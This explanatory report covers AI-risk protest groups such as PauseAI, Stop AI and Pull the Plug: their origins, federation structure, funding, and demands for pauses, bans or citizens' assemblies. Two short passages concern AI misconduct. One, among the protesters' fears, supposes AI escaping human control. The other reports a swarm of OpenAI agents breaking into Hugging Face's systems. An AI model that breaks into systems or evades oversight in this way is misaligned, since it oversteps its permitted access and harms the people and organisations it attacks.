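# Single-issue protest movements about AI risk: how they are organised and how the public receives them

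## What AI-risk protest movements are and how protest can work

AI-risk protest movements are groups of citizens who march, petition and occasionally blockade offices to stop or slow work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. They are single-issue movements, which means each campaigns on one problem, usually with one demand. The most common demand is a pause, a temporary halt to training more capable systems until developers or governments meet stated conditions. The movements are young and small. PauseAI, the best known, began in the Netherlands in 2023, and the largest marches so far have drawn hundreds of people.

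### What the protesters fear

The protesters fear that companies will build AI more capable than people at almost everything and then lose control of it. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing out every behaviour by hand, and they do not fully understand what the training produces. A system might therefore end up pursuing something its developers never intended. They can notice this and switch the system off while it is weaker than they are, but they may be unable to once it is better than they are at planning, hacking and persuasion. In the worst case nearly everyone dies, which is what campaigners mean by extinction risk.

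Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes people who marched in 2026 on what they fear. One, a 33-year-old named Chris, said that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "could potentially extinguish human life in its quest to attain further power". He admitted that this sounded like science fiction, and distinguished it from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, which he also thought important.

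Some prominent experts share the worry. In the press release for its first protest, PauseAI (2023) cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of current AI methods who have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. The group also said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI will end humanity. This is a campaigning group's summary, and it implies that the other half put the chance below 10%. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes another expert, who accused governments of letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being.

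Other experts think the fear is misplaced, or at least badly timed. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, was among those who called the early campaign for a pause sensationalist. Such critics argue that talk of a science-fiction future draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions by algorithms. Bill Gates did not think that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. PauseAI (2026) quoted a campaigner who claimed "scientific consensus" that superintelligent systems "could have catastrophic consequences", but researchers can agree that a catastrophe is possible and still disagree widely about how likely it is.

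### From an open letter to street protest

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that outside auditors would check. The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general. Their worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation.

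The letter had more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023), and 27,565 by 5 May. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, described it as a way to put pressure on a whole industry at once. He argued that no executive could stop alone because shareholders would push back, but that with enough public pressure on everyone, they could all stop together. PauseAI later used these remarks to recruit protesters. The six months passed without such a pause.

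Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he had put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk, and the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the open letter inspired the group's name. PauseAI extended Tegmark's argument. It argued that companies would not give up their competitive position voluntarily, so governments had to impose the pause, but that no government wanted to go first either. It therefore asked for an international summit.

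Before turning to street protest, people who worried about advanced AI had mostly relied on insider advocacy. They took jobs in AI companies and governments, gave expert advice and lobbied in private. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from a news site about AI, credits this approach with results including transparency rules in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its law. The industry's backers also put more than $100 million into a network of political committees to support candidates friendly to AI. These events strengthened the case for mobilising the public among people already inclined to distrust the companies. The writer Anton Leicht disagrees, and predicts that a mass movement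 would fall for simplistic slogans and confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals.

Six groups show the range of this public campaigning:

- PauseAI is an international network of volunteers and national chapters that wants frontier AI development to stop until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control.
- PauseAI US is a separate organisation under Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, and it rejects any protest that involves breaking the law.
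- PauseAI UK, which Joseph Miller leads, is the British chapter and has co-organised marches past the London offices of AI companies.
- Stop AI is a San Francisco group that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started in 2024, after Elmore had expelled them from PauseAI for favouring civil disobedience.
- Stop the AI Race, under the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, asks the head of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to a pause on condition that all the others do the same, a demand that Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes from its website.
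- Pull the Plug is a British group that campaigns on the present harms of AI and wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

### The chain from protest to effect

In *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (2004) writes that a social movement runs a sustained campaign that goes beyond any single event. The campaign always links at least three parties: the people who make a claim, the authorities on whom they make it, and a public. The authorities can be governments, but they can also be owners of property whose decisions affect many people's welfare, which fairly describes an AI company.

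Protest can connect these parties in a chain. People turn out, and journalists report it. Some of those who see the reports change their view or come to rank the issue higher among their concerns (its salience rises). Politicians or companies notice and respond. PauseAI UK describes a version of this as its own strategy in *One year of PauseAI UK*. The group expects large numbers of organised citizens to create public pressure, and that pressure to create the political momentum for a pause.

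Each link can fail. If few people come, there may be nothing to report. But *Go Mobilize*, which compares AI protests with earlier campaigns against genetically modified crops, notes that small protests in both movements have won outsized coverage. Journalists may also cover something other than the demand. In April 2026, Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, but reporters still wanted to talk to Elmore about him.

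Protest coverage that does reach the public may move people in opposite directions. Democracy Uprising's *How to make sure your disruptive protest helps your cause*, a guide for activists, describes this as normal. The same action that wins active supporters and sympathetic onlookers will also put other people off and rouse opponents, so the balance between these effects is what matters.

The last link seemed weakest in *Go Mobilize*, which found few policymakers who saw AI as a threat to human existence and could not establish whether any supported a pause. AI developers respond less to short-term profit than biotechnology firms did, so a campaign that drives away their customers may not stop them, although public pressure has changed some decisions at large technology companies. A shocking event, however, could achieve much of what the earlier links are meant to achieve. In Europe, such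 events quickly shifted opinion on GM crops and helped bring about stricter regulation.

Politicians watch the news themselves, so they may also react to a protest before public opinion changes. Leuschner (2024) argues that policy change becomes more likely when politicians meet protesters, listen to their demands or take up the issue inside their own party, and notes that few studies compare how different kinds of protest affect these first reactions. AI protesters often target companies directly. Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office because he thought a one-day protest put no pressure on a company. Protesters at a San Francisco march in September 2026 urged OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit their jobs, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

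Researchers know less about the whole chain than about its separate steps. In a 2025 research proposal, *Protest, Public opinion and Electoral preferences*, the political scientist Ruud Wouters, who has run several of the main experiments in this field, still described the interplay of protest and public opinion as "critically overlooked".

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether a protest "worked" may have any of four outcomes in mind. Support for the cause is agreement with the protesters' demands, for example that governments should halt the training of larger AI systems. Support for the group is a good opinion of the protesters. Willingness to act is readiness to sign, donate, join or march. Influence on decisions means a government or company does something it would not otherwise have done. Any of these can change without the others, and evidence about one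 is weak evidence about the rest.

A protest group can be unpopular and still help its cause. Insulate Britain, a climate group, blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, and the public disliked the roadblocks. Yet researchers at Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest, credit the group with a massive rise in the profile of home insulation. Insulate Britain declared that its direct action had failed to achieve its goals, but more moderate organisations gained ground and, according to Transformer, won policy changes. However, more attention to an issue doesn't necessarily mean more agreement, and insulation could have risen on the agenda for other reasons, such as energy prices.

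The AI movement already has people who support its cause but don't protest. Elmore has said that PauseAI US protests are often very small because the people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", though this is only one organiser's impression.

### Worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment

Protesters can control much of what others see, though not how others respond. Tilly argued that movements everywhere try to display the same four qualities. They show worthiness through sober behaviour, neat clothes and the presence of clergy or mothers with children. They show unity by wearing matching badges, singing together and marching in ranks. They show numbers through headcounts, petition signatures and full streets, and commitment by braving bad weather, resisting repression or making open sacrifices.

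AI protesters also try to show commitment, worthiness and unity, with uneven success. A hunger strike is the plainest display of commitment. Citing Turing Award winners lends PauseAI worthiness, and Elmore told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages to avoid being associated with extreme views. Unity is harder to show. Stop the AI Race has a single official demand, but signs at its San Francisco march in July 2026 ranged from "Pause AI" to "Stop slop", and marchers complained about rents, job losses and the environment as well as existential risk. Financial Express reports that Trazzi also led chants of expletives against two chief executives, which a bystander might well count against the protesters' worthiness.

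Experiments on other movements suggest which qualities of a protest matter, and to whom. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian politicians television news items about protests and varied how the protesters appeared. According to Pacific Standard's *Political Protests Can Indeed Work*, the protesters numbered either about 500 or more than 5,000, carried banners with either one message or many separate grievances, and either walked peacefully with their children or broke windows and scuffled with police. What the politicians saw changed their views of the issue, and the protest's size and unity had the largest effects. The smaller demonstration was about as big as the largest AI marches to date.

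Ordinary citizens responded to somewhat different features. Wouters ran a similar pair of experiments with members of the public for *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019), one in the United States on police brutality, and added diversity to Tilly's list. People's existing opinions strongly affected how they judged the protesters, but demonstrations also won more support when participants were diverse, well behaved and united, partly because viewers then identified with them more. Size did not have a consistent effect across the two experiments.

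*How Tilly's WUNC Works* (the acronym stands for the four qualities) reports three online experiments that also tested people's willingness to join a movement. Participants rated a movement higher on those qualities, and were more willing to take part, when it combined a single issue with a demographically mixed membership. This is encouraging for a single-issue group like PauseAI, if it can attract a varied membership. In its call to a London march, *March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug appeals to young people, workers, parents and campaigners, but over a much wider set of complaints.

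None of these experiments concerned AI. Participants also reported their opinions and intentions immediately after seeing or reading about a protest, and these answers may not predict how a parliament votes or whether people join a march.

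## How the groups are organised and funded

PauseAI started as a server on Discord, a chat platform, where Meindertsma gathered volunteers in 2023. Most had never organised anything before. They held weekly calls, handed out flyers and founded groups in their own countries. At one stage about twenty people led the network, and a different mix came to each meeting. In December 2025 PauseAI moved to a small paid team under Maxime Fournes, who had worked as a machine-learning engineer and then run the French chapter, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. The new team then wrote down who could make which decisions.

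### The federation charter

In March, the international body PauseAI Global (2026) issued a charter that describes a federation. Its groups share a mission, values and a message, but otherwise have a good deal of autonomy. They fall into tiers according to how mature and accountable they are.

A local PauseAI group is an informal gathering of people in one city, region or country. It needs approval from the lead of its national chapter, or from the organising director at PauseAI Global, before it can use PauseAI's resources and appear on the website. A chapter, which is usually national, has to show that it can run sustained campaigns, keep a core team together and uphold PauseAI's standards. It gets more support than a local group and has more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

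Every chapter adopts the same short set of documents: the core values, the mission statement, the public positions, guidance on messages and a code of conduct. It may add to them but not contradict them. Chapters decide almost everything else themselves. For example, the French chapter asked candidates in municipal elections to sign pledges on AI safety, and the German chapter collected signatures from 152 professors for a statement calling for limits on AI.

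For campaigns across the whole federation, PauseAI's organisation page says that the executive team (the chief executive, the organising director and the communications director) picks the theme after consulting the chapters, which then adapt it. In 2026 the theme was jobs, and the French chapter ran a public survey, held demonstrations in three cities at once and brought in six partner organisations. Experienced volunteers can object to the executive team's plans through an advisory council, but its members join by invitation and are expected to respect the team's decision once it is made. A board approves the strategy and the budget but stays out of daily work.

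PauseAI Global has a few ways to keep its chapters' message consistent. It licenses its name to them and can revoke the licence. Local groups pass press enquiries to their national chapter, which passes important ones to the communications director. PauseAI Global also wants to own chapters' web domains and social media accounts so that it can withdraw them, but it had not finished taking ownership by the summer of 2026. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* covers events and online spaces, and asks people to criticise ideas, not each other.

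### Two organisations with almost the same name

These arrangements do not apply to PauseAI US, which PauseAI lists as a separate nonprofit corporation that registered in California in January 2024. Until that December, another organisation, Manifund, received donations on its behalf. PauseAI US then obtained its own charitable status, as Elmore (2024) told potential donors in *AMA*. It has its own leaders and network, and works with the federation only informally. By its own count, it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states and held 194 meetings with lawmakers.

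An outsider could easily miss the distinction between PauseAI and PauseAI US. In early 2026 PauseAI named PauseAI US as an example of the national organisations in its network, and listed Elmore alongside the heads of the national chapters. A few months later PauseAI was telling donors that PauseAI US was a distinct entity with a different approach. In late summer it emailed its supporters to say that it no longer endorsed the American group's leadership because of what it regarded as attacks on people's character.

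The email set off a long argument on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. In the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one person recalled hesitating to join PauseAI UK because they had assumed that the international organisation approved of Elmore's manner. Another pointed out that large donors who disliked PauseAI US might refuse to support PauseAI as well, and some suggested that the international body should change its own name. These commenters already follow the field closely, so their comments don't show whether the general public is confused, or even knows that there are two organisations. But the shared name seems to have caused trouble for newcomers and donors, on whom a small movement depends heavily.

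### From sign-up to organiser

PauseAI said in 2025 that new volunteers sign up on its website or on Discord, and a member of the onboarding team then invites them to a one-to-one call. On the call, they are asked to help an existing local group, start a new one, or join a team that handles a job such as the website.

People who want to start a national group get more help. PauseAI offers them a first meeting and contacts everyone in their country who has already signed up. They can then apply for small grants, coaching, flyers and posters. In *National Groups*, PauseAI asks them to follow the general strategy but expects them to adapt it to local conditions.

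In Germany, a volunteer who works full time on local groups plans the first event with people in a new city, travels there and helps them hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call with the other groups. PauseAI US also relies on volunteers to lead its groups. In one call for applicants, it looked for people who knew something about AI governance and could spare five to ten hours a week.

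Many more people show interest than do regular work. An older PauseAI list of achievements includes more than 2,000 Discord members and more than 100 volunteers. In 2026 Miller estimated that perhaps 100 people in Britain would fairly reliably come to an event when asked, and that about 20 gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes. Each figure describes a single point in time and doesn't show how many people tried to do more and gave up, or how many only wanted to read the chat.

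Volunteers' accounts give a better idea of where people get stuck. One Australian spent about six hours writing his first email to a politician. The meeting that followed went badly and left him confused and demoralised. The Australian chapter now shares sample emails and can send an experienced volunteer to a first meeting. PauseAI says some of its early groups collapsed when one or two central people got busy or moved away. By mid-2026, newcomers were arriving faster than the federation could take them in, so some may never get properly started.

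PauseAI wants volunteers to recruit people they already know and train them to recruit others. A 1986 study by the sociologist Doug McAdam offers some support for this approach. It compared people who took part in Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, with applicants who withdrew. The two groups were about equally committed to the cause, but those who went had stronger ties to other participants and more experience of activism. Handing out flyers about AI is far less dangerous, so friends may matter less there, but they could well affect whether a volunteer agrees to give up every weekend.

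### What a dedicated organiser changed in Britain

PauseAI UK gives some idea of what funding an organiser does for a movement. Miller had been involved since the first protest in May 2023, and in 2025 he began to spend most of his time on the chapter, while PauseAI Global paid for the chapter's staff and other costs. Until then he had run it largely by himself, and its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

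Over the following year the chapter held two training conferences for PauseAI volunteers, in London for about 60 people and in Brussels for about 80. It published an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, signed by more than 60 British politicians, and co-organised the march of about 300 people in February 2026. It also hired a deputy director and helped volunteers start groups in other cities. All this cost around £100,000 a year at the latest rate.

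Miller also claimed that attendance at the chapter's protests had doubled about every seven months. A reader who checked the figures doubted this, because turnout had been flat between late 2023 and mid-2024 and had dipped in February 2025, and perhaps half of the 300 marchers in 2026 had come with Pull the Plug. Miller accepted most of this, though he thought PauseAI's share was more than half. He said the dip occurred because he had been busy and had put much less work into that protest. The dip is arguably better evidence of an organiser's value than the growth curve, since turnout fell when he did less work.

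The evidence still comes from one chapter, with no comparison group. AI was in the news far more in 2026 than in 2023, and London has an unusually large number of people who work on AI safety, so some of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

### The money

PauseAI said in the summer of 2026 that it had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and had a presence in more than 15 countries. That total, which excludes PauseAI US, averages under $200,000 a year. The organisation said that its existing funds would last until October 2026 and that it now needed $300,000 a year to survive, because it had taken on a paid team. With about $1 million a year, it would hire two more regional organisers, hire people to run policy, operations and fundraising, and start building chapters in Asia. With $3.5 million, it would hire five regional organisers and pay for advertising campaigns.

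These groups have had precarious funding before. Elmore told donors in 2024 that PauseAI US had unexpectedly received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a major funder of work on AI risk that had previously given it several smaller grants. An organisation that relies on one or two funders can lose most of its budget in a single decision. Relying on small donors is less risky but brings in less money. PauseAI's supporters put up €21,000 to match other people's donations at Christmas 2025, an amount that would cover less than a month of the survival budget.

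The federation passed some of this problem on to its chapters, which now have to raise their own money. PauseAI Global could pay for the British chapter only until the middle of 2026. In a crowdfunding appeal on Manifund, PauseAI UK reported that it had about three months of funds left even at minimal spending. It had raised around £13,000 in two months, enough to cover about seven weeks of its usual costs. As of July, the appeal had attracted no offers. The French chapter had stronger finances, with more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll. PauseAI called it the first chapter to sustain itself.

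PauseAI drew more volunteers as AI became front-page news. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and in September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a press report from October, PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The group held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week.

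PauseAI was still active after October. In November, PauseAI UK brought hundreds of people onto the streets of London, Yeni Şafak reported. This doesn't show whether PauseAI Global found the money it needed, since volunteers can march without pay and the British chapter raises its own funds. The wider shortage had not ended. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a survey of such groups from late November, argued that they remained badly underfunded and could put more money to use within weeks. Gates used to run a grassroots group and was appealing for donations to the field, and the groups mostly wrote their own entries, so the survey is closer to informed advocacy than to an audit.

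### How the other groups differ

Stop AI, Stop the AI Race and Pull the Plug all started later than PauseAI, and for different reasons. Stop AI grew out of the dispute over civil disobedience, and its members' willingness to engage in it sets the group apart. Stop the AI Race centres on Trazzi, and looks more like a campaign that people join for a march or a hunger strike than an organisation with branches. It is much less clear how either group makes decisions than how PauseAI does.

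According to Transformer, Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. By October 2026 it had about 300 members, most aged between 20 and 40. The group lists a small team with separate people for content, campaigns, fundraising, technology and media. It raises money from memberships, foundations and individual donors.

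Its members can apparently organise in very small groups. Formosa Deportiva describes four people, one of whom had never taken direct action before, meeting in a bar to plan how to disrupt a technology industry dinner. A PauseAI chapter could not do this without breaking with the federation's approach.

The organisers also told Formosa Deportiva that Pull the Plug has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. This is awkward for a group that objects to a few technology companies making decisions without the public, though someone in the industry could have good reasons to donate anonymously. Several other campaigns against the race to build AI take money from technology insiders. Such funding need not compromise them, but it makes it easier for opponents to question their independence.

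### Small, northern and divided

*AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), Social Change Lab's study of the whole movement before the events of 2026, found that the response from civil society was small, concentrated in the Global North and split over strategy. Some groups worked on harms that people already suffer, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, and others on the risk of extinction. Civic initiatives on AI safety received less than 0.1% of global spending on AI. Companies spend so much on AI that almost any civic movement would look tiny by this measure, so PauseAI's trouble in raising $300,000 is better evidence of weak funding.

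PauseAI's list of chapters from early 2026 fits the geographical finding. Eleven of the thirteen countries listed are in Europe, North America or Australia, and the other two are Kenya and Nigeria. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia, which is a serious gap for a group that wants a treaty China would have to sign. It has argued that pressure in many countries can get the major powers to negotiate. Some potential donors are sceptical, because the most advanced AI comes from the United States and China, where the federation has no chapter.

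Rogers and colleagues recommended more coordination, more infrastructure and funding that helps people to mobilise locally. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab lists resources among five things it thinks a movement needs, along with grievances, leaders, political openings and trigger events. Trigger events, such as the Chernobyl disaster, mostly amplify movements that already exist. The jump in PauseAI's sign-ups in 2026 fits this pattern. It also shows why infrastructure matters, because the federation already struggled to take in about 200 applicants a month and then received more than three times as many in a week.

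### How much should the centre control?

PauseAI has practical reasons to control its message. A director of the Australian chapter estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Without discipline, a movement for a pause could gradually become a movement against AI in general. Consistency probably also helps persuade politicians, since a united protest did more to change their views in the Belgian experiments. A group that can lose its licence also has a reason to keep violent people away.

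Some critics argue that once a movement has gathered enough political support, more skilful operators will take it over. AI companies might, for instance, set up a sham body to regulate themselves and persuade campaigners to accept it. PauseAI replies that a clear demand and a firm structure make this harder. But a small leadership team is also an easy target for capture, so it helps if people elsewhere in the network can spot a bad idea. At one meeting of national chapters, somebody proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI. Within minutes, a representative who had worked on climate change warned that companies could use such guidelines to look responsible, as polluters had done.

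Local groups also know their own politicians and newspapers, and they can act faster than a central team. PauseAI believes that volunteers who are responsible for a project tend to stay longer than those who carry out instructions. These seem good reasons to set the demand and the rule against violence centrally and leave most other decisions to the chapters, which is roughly what the charter does.

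However, the charter's power over a group depends on how much the group needs the central organisation. PauseAI US had its name two years before the charter existed. When PauseAI Global fell out with the American group's leaders, it emailed supporters, and the group kept its name. A new local group that relies on PauseAI for grants and a place on the website would lose much more from a break than the French chapter, which has its own members and pays its own staff.

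## How a group chooses a narrow or a broad demand

An AI protest group can make a narrow demand, which asks for one specific change that somebody can grant or refuse. Or it can make a broad demand, which covers several harms or groups of people, or calls for change in general. A narrow demand is easier to explain and to check, but a broad one gives more people a reason to join a protest. The groups that have marched since 2023 have made different choices, and their demands also differ in who has the power to grant them.

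| Who makes the demand | What they want | Who could grant it | How one would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty that halts frontier AI development worldwide | National governments, above all the United States and China | The treaty is in force and inspectors can check training |
| London marchers, February 2026 | Public backing for a pause from company heads | Each chief executive alone | The executive says so in public |
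| Stop the AI Race | An international halt to training larger models, with existing ones left in use | The leading developers together, or their governments | Outsiders can confirm that training has stopped |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on AI that is smarter than people | Legislatures, starting with the US Congress | A ban is law and the companies have closed their projects |
| Pull the Plug | Citizens' assemblies whose decisions bind the government | The British government and Parliament | An assembly has met and Parliament has enacted its decisions |

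### PauseAI's treaty

PauseAI wants a treaty because no company or country wants to stop first. Its *Theory of Change* adds that people underestimate how fast AI is improving and struggle to take in how bad the outcome could be. The group's volunteers protest to attract attention and recruits, and write to and meet with politicians to get a treaty onto the agenda.

PauseAI sees two ways to reach a global halt. A few countries could start negotiations and others could join later, as happened with the treaties against blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The other way is to interrupt the supply of computer chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips developers use to train AI, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. PauseAI argues that if any one of these companies stopped, the whole industry would have to stop too. A single company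 or its government could then grant the demand, although the company would give up much of its income. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so this route would probably slow the growth of AI well before it stopped any training.

In an older version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) said that every member state of the United Nations would sign the treaty. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would approve large training runs and the release of new models. It could detect secret training by tracking chips, inspecting data centres, monitoring electricity use and rewarding whistleblowers. Narrow systems, such as software that spots cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

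Getting every country to sign an agreement would be difficult. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a more technical proposal, relies instead on a coalition led by the United States and China. It would cap the computing power used to train a model and check compliance by tracking chips and how developers use them. It would also prohibit some research, which seems much harder to check because a few researchers are less conspicuous than a data centre.

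Anyone could see whether governments had signed such a treaty, but it would be harder to tell when they should lift the pause. PauseAI's condition is that developers know how to build powerful AI safely and that the systems stay under democratic control, and people will disagree about when that is true. In 2024 the group accepted that the safety problem might be unsolvable, in which case it wanted governments never to allow the training. So the pause differs from a ban mainly in who has to prove what before development can restart.

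### What a chief executive can grant

The London marchers of February 2026 made a much narrower demand of the companies. They asked chief executives to support a pause publicly, which an executive could do in one sentence. PauseAI (2026) called this a first step towards binding international regulation. According to PauseAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already supported a pause in principle, and the race went on. The marchers' demand of the British government was broader. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition wanted ministers to back both a global pause and binding citizens' assemblies.

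Stop the AI Race wants each company head to promise a pause if all the others do the same. The group had some reason to think this was achievable. It pointed out on the page for its March march in San Francisco that Hassabis had said at Davos in January that he was open to a conditional pause, and that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race (Stop The AI Race, 2026). The condition also addresses the usual excuse that a company that stops alone will lose to the others.

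But the companies could all keep this promise without ever pausing. Each chief executive would be promising to stop training only if the others do, so if every company continued, nobody would have broken their word. To pause, the companies would also need a common starting date and a way to check on each other.

In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Sloan (2026) quotes an Anthropic Institute statement that comes close to the promise the protesters want. The institute expected the company to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did too and everyone could verify it. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026), the group's leader replied that an executive who "expects" to do something has not committed to it. Trazzi is right about the wording, but the exchange shows that a company can come very close to granting even a precise demand. The protesters then have to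 explain to everyone else why this isn't enough.

Trazzi's group wants the promise as a step towards an international agreement, which Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* describes. Developers everywhere, including in China, would temporarily stop training larger and more capable models, and researchers would move to narrower applications and to safety. People could keep using the models they already rely on, which makes this easier on the public than a demand to switch systems off. Earlier in the year, SFist (2026) complained that the group was not explicit about what it wanted a pause to accomplish.

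By the summer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies' own leaders increasingly thought that a slowdown might be necessary but that none of them could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. In September, after Amodei and Sam Altman had called for governments to step in, Trazzi's group changed its target and asked the mayor of San Francisco and the city's board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. City politicians are easier to reach than the White House, but it is doubtful that they could enforce a pause, and a company could train its models elsewhere.

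### A permanent ban

Stop AI's headline demand sounds as narrow as PauseAI's, but its full proposal is much broader. The group wants governments to permanently ban the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that is smarter than people. It argues that nobody can prove by experiment that such a system will stay safe forever, so no developer could meet a condition for lifting the ban. A 2025 version of the full proposal also calls on governments to destroy every existing model as capable as GPT-4, disband the companies that build such models, and prohibit all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It would let workers in each profession vote to keep AI out of that profession.

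Some of this would go further than the group seems to intend. Stop AI proposes an eventual limit of 10<sup>12</sup> calculations for training any system of the type that underlies modern AI, and hopes that this will leave room for specialised tools. Training GPT-4 took about 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, ten trillion times as many. The group compares its limit to the power of the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but the IBM figure is a speed (calculations per second), while a training limit is a total. An ordinary phone could reach that total within seconds or minutes, so the limit would rule out nearly every useful system of this kind. Opponents could use the proposal against anyone who chants "Stop AI" at a march, though few of those marchers will have read it.

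A legislature would have to pass the ban, and Stop AI plans to start in the United States. It hopes to get 3.5% of the population, about 12 million Americans, to protest actively and peacefully. The figure comes from research on campaigns to overthrow governments, so it is weak evidence of how many people it takes to get a technology banned.

In September 2026 a version of the demand reached Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. A slogan needs definitions and rules before it can become law. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It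 also pauses advanced development until a new federal regulator is running with clear rules. It would be easy to tell whether Congress had passed the bill, but people would dispute the definition from the first day. When Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president was saying that the company's newest model might already count as AGI.

### Binding citizens' assemblies

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* explains that members of a citizens' assembly are chosen at random to roughly match the population, then study an issue and recommend policy. The report it describes calls for a permanent assembly on AI so that the public can help shape decisions. Pull the Plug goes further and wants an assembly's decisions to have legal force. A citizen's petition on the UK Parliament's website, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*,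 called for the same but has since closed.

If a group demands a binding assembly, anyone can tell whether the government has held one, but people can dispute whether it was binding. Ministers can promise to accept whatever the assembly decides, then delay acting on it or pass a weaker version. Transformer notes that earlier movements on climate and economics often asked for assemblies and rarely made much progress.

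Unlike the other groups, Pull the Plug is asking for a procedure, an assembly, and can't know what the result will be. The assembly might vote for a pause, for labels on AI images, or for faster development with better protection for workers. That makes it easier for people with different complaints to support the demand together, but a group that wants a pause above all else could help to win the assembly and still not get one.

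### Do narrow demands win more often?

The best-known evidence comes from sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson sampled 53 American groups that had challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. He recorded whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. About half won new advantages. Single-issue groups did better than groups with several issues, and groups that wanted to remove or replace their opponents rarely succeeded.

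Other sociologists reanalysed the same 53 cases. Jack Goldstone argued in 1980 that once he set aside the groups that wanted to displace their opponents, a group's organisation and tactics made little difference, and that success tended to come when the country was in crisis. Gamson disputed this. In 1992 Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof again found that aiming to displace an opponent made success less likely, as did internal splits. The evidence that a single issue helps a group is therefore weaker than the evidence that trying to displace an opponent hurts it.

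Stop AI wants to disband companies, which is displacement in Gamson's sense. PauseAI and Stop the AI Race want companies to give up one activity and would let them stay in business. The companies may still see this as a threat to their business, since investors value them largely for models they have yet to build. If Gamson's result applies to AI at all, it probably counts more against Stop AI's demand than against Pull the Plug's, although Pull the Plug has a much wider range of complaints.

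Fifty-three groups are too few for researchers to separate many causes, which is one reason for caution. Another is that many of the groups sought a gain their members could see, such as union recognition, whereas nobody would see a catastrophe if a pause prevented it.

### Unity of message and variety of people

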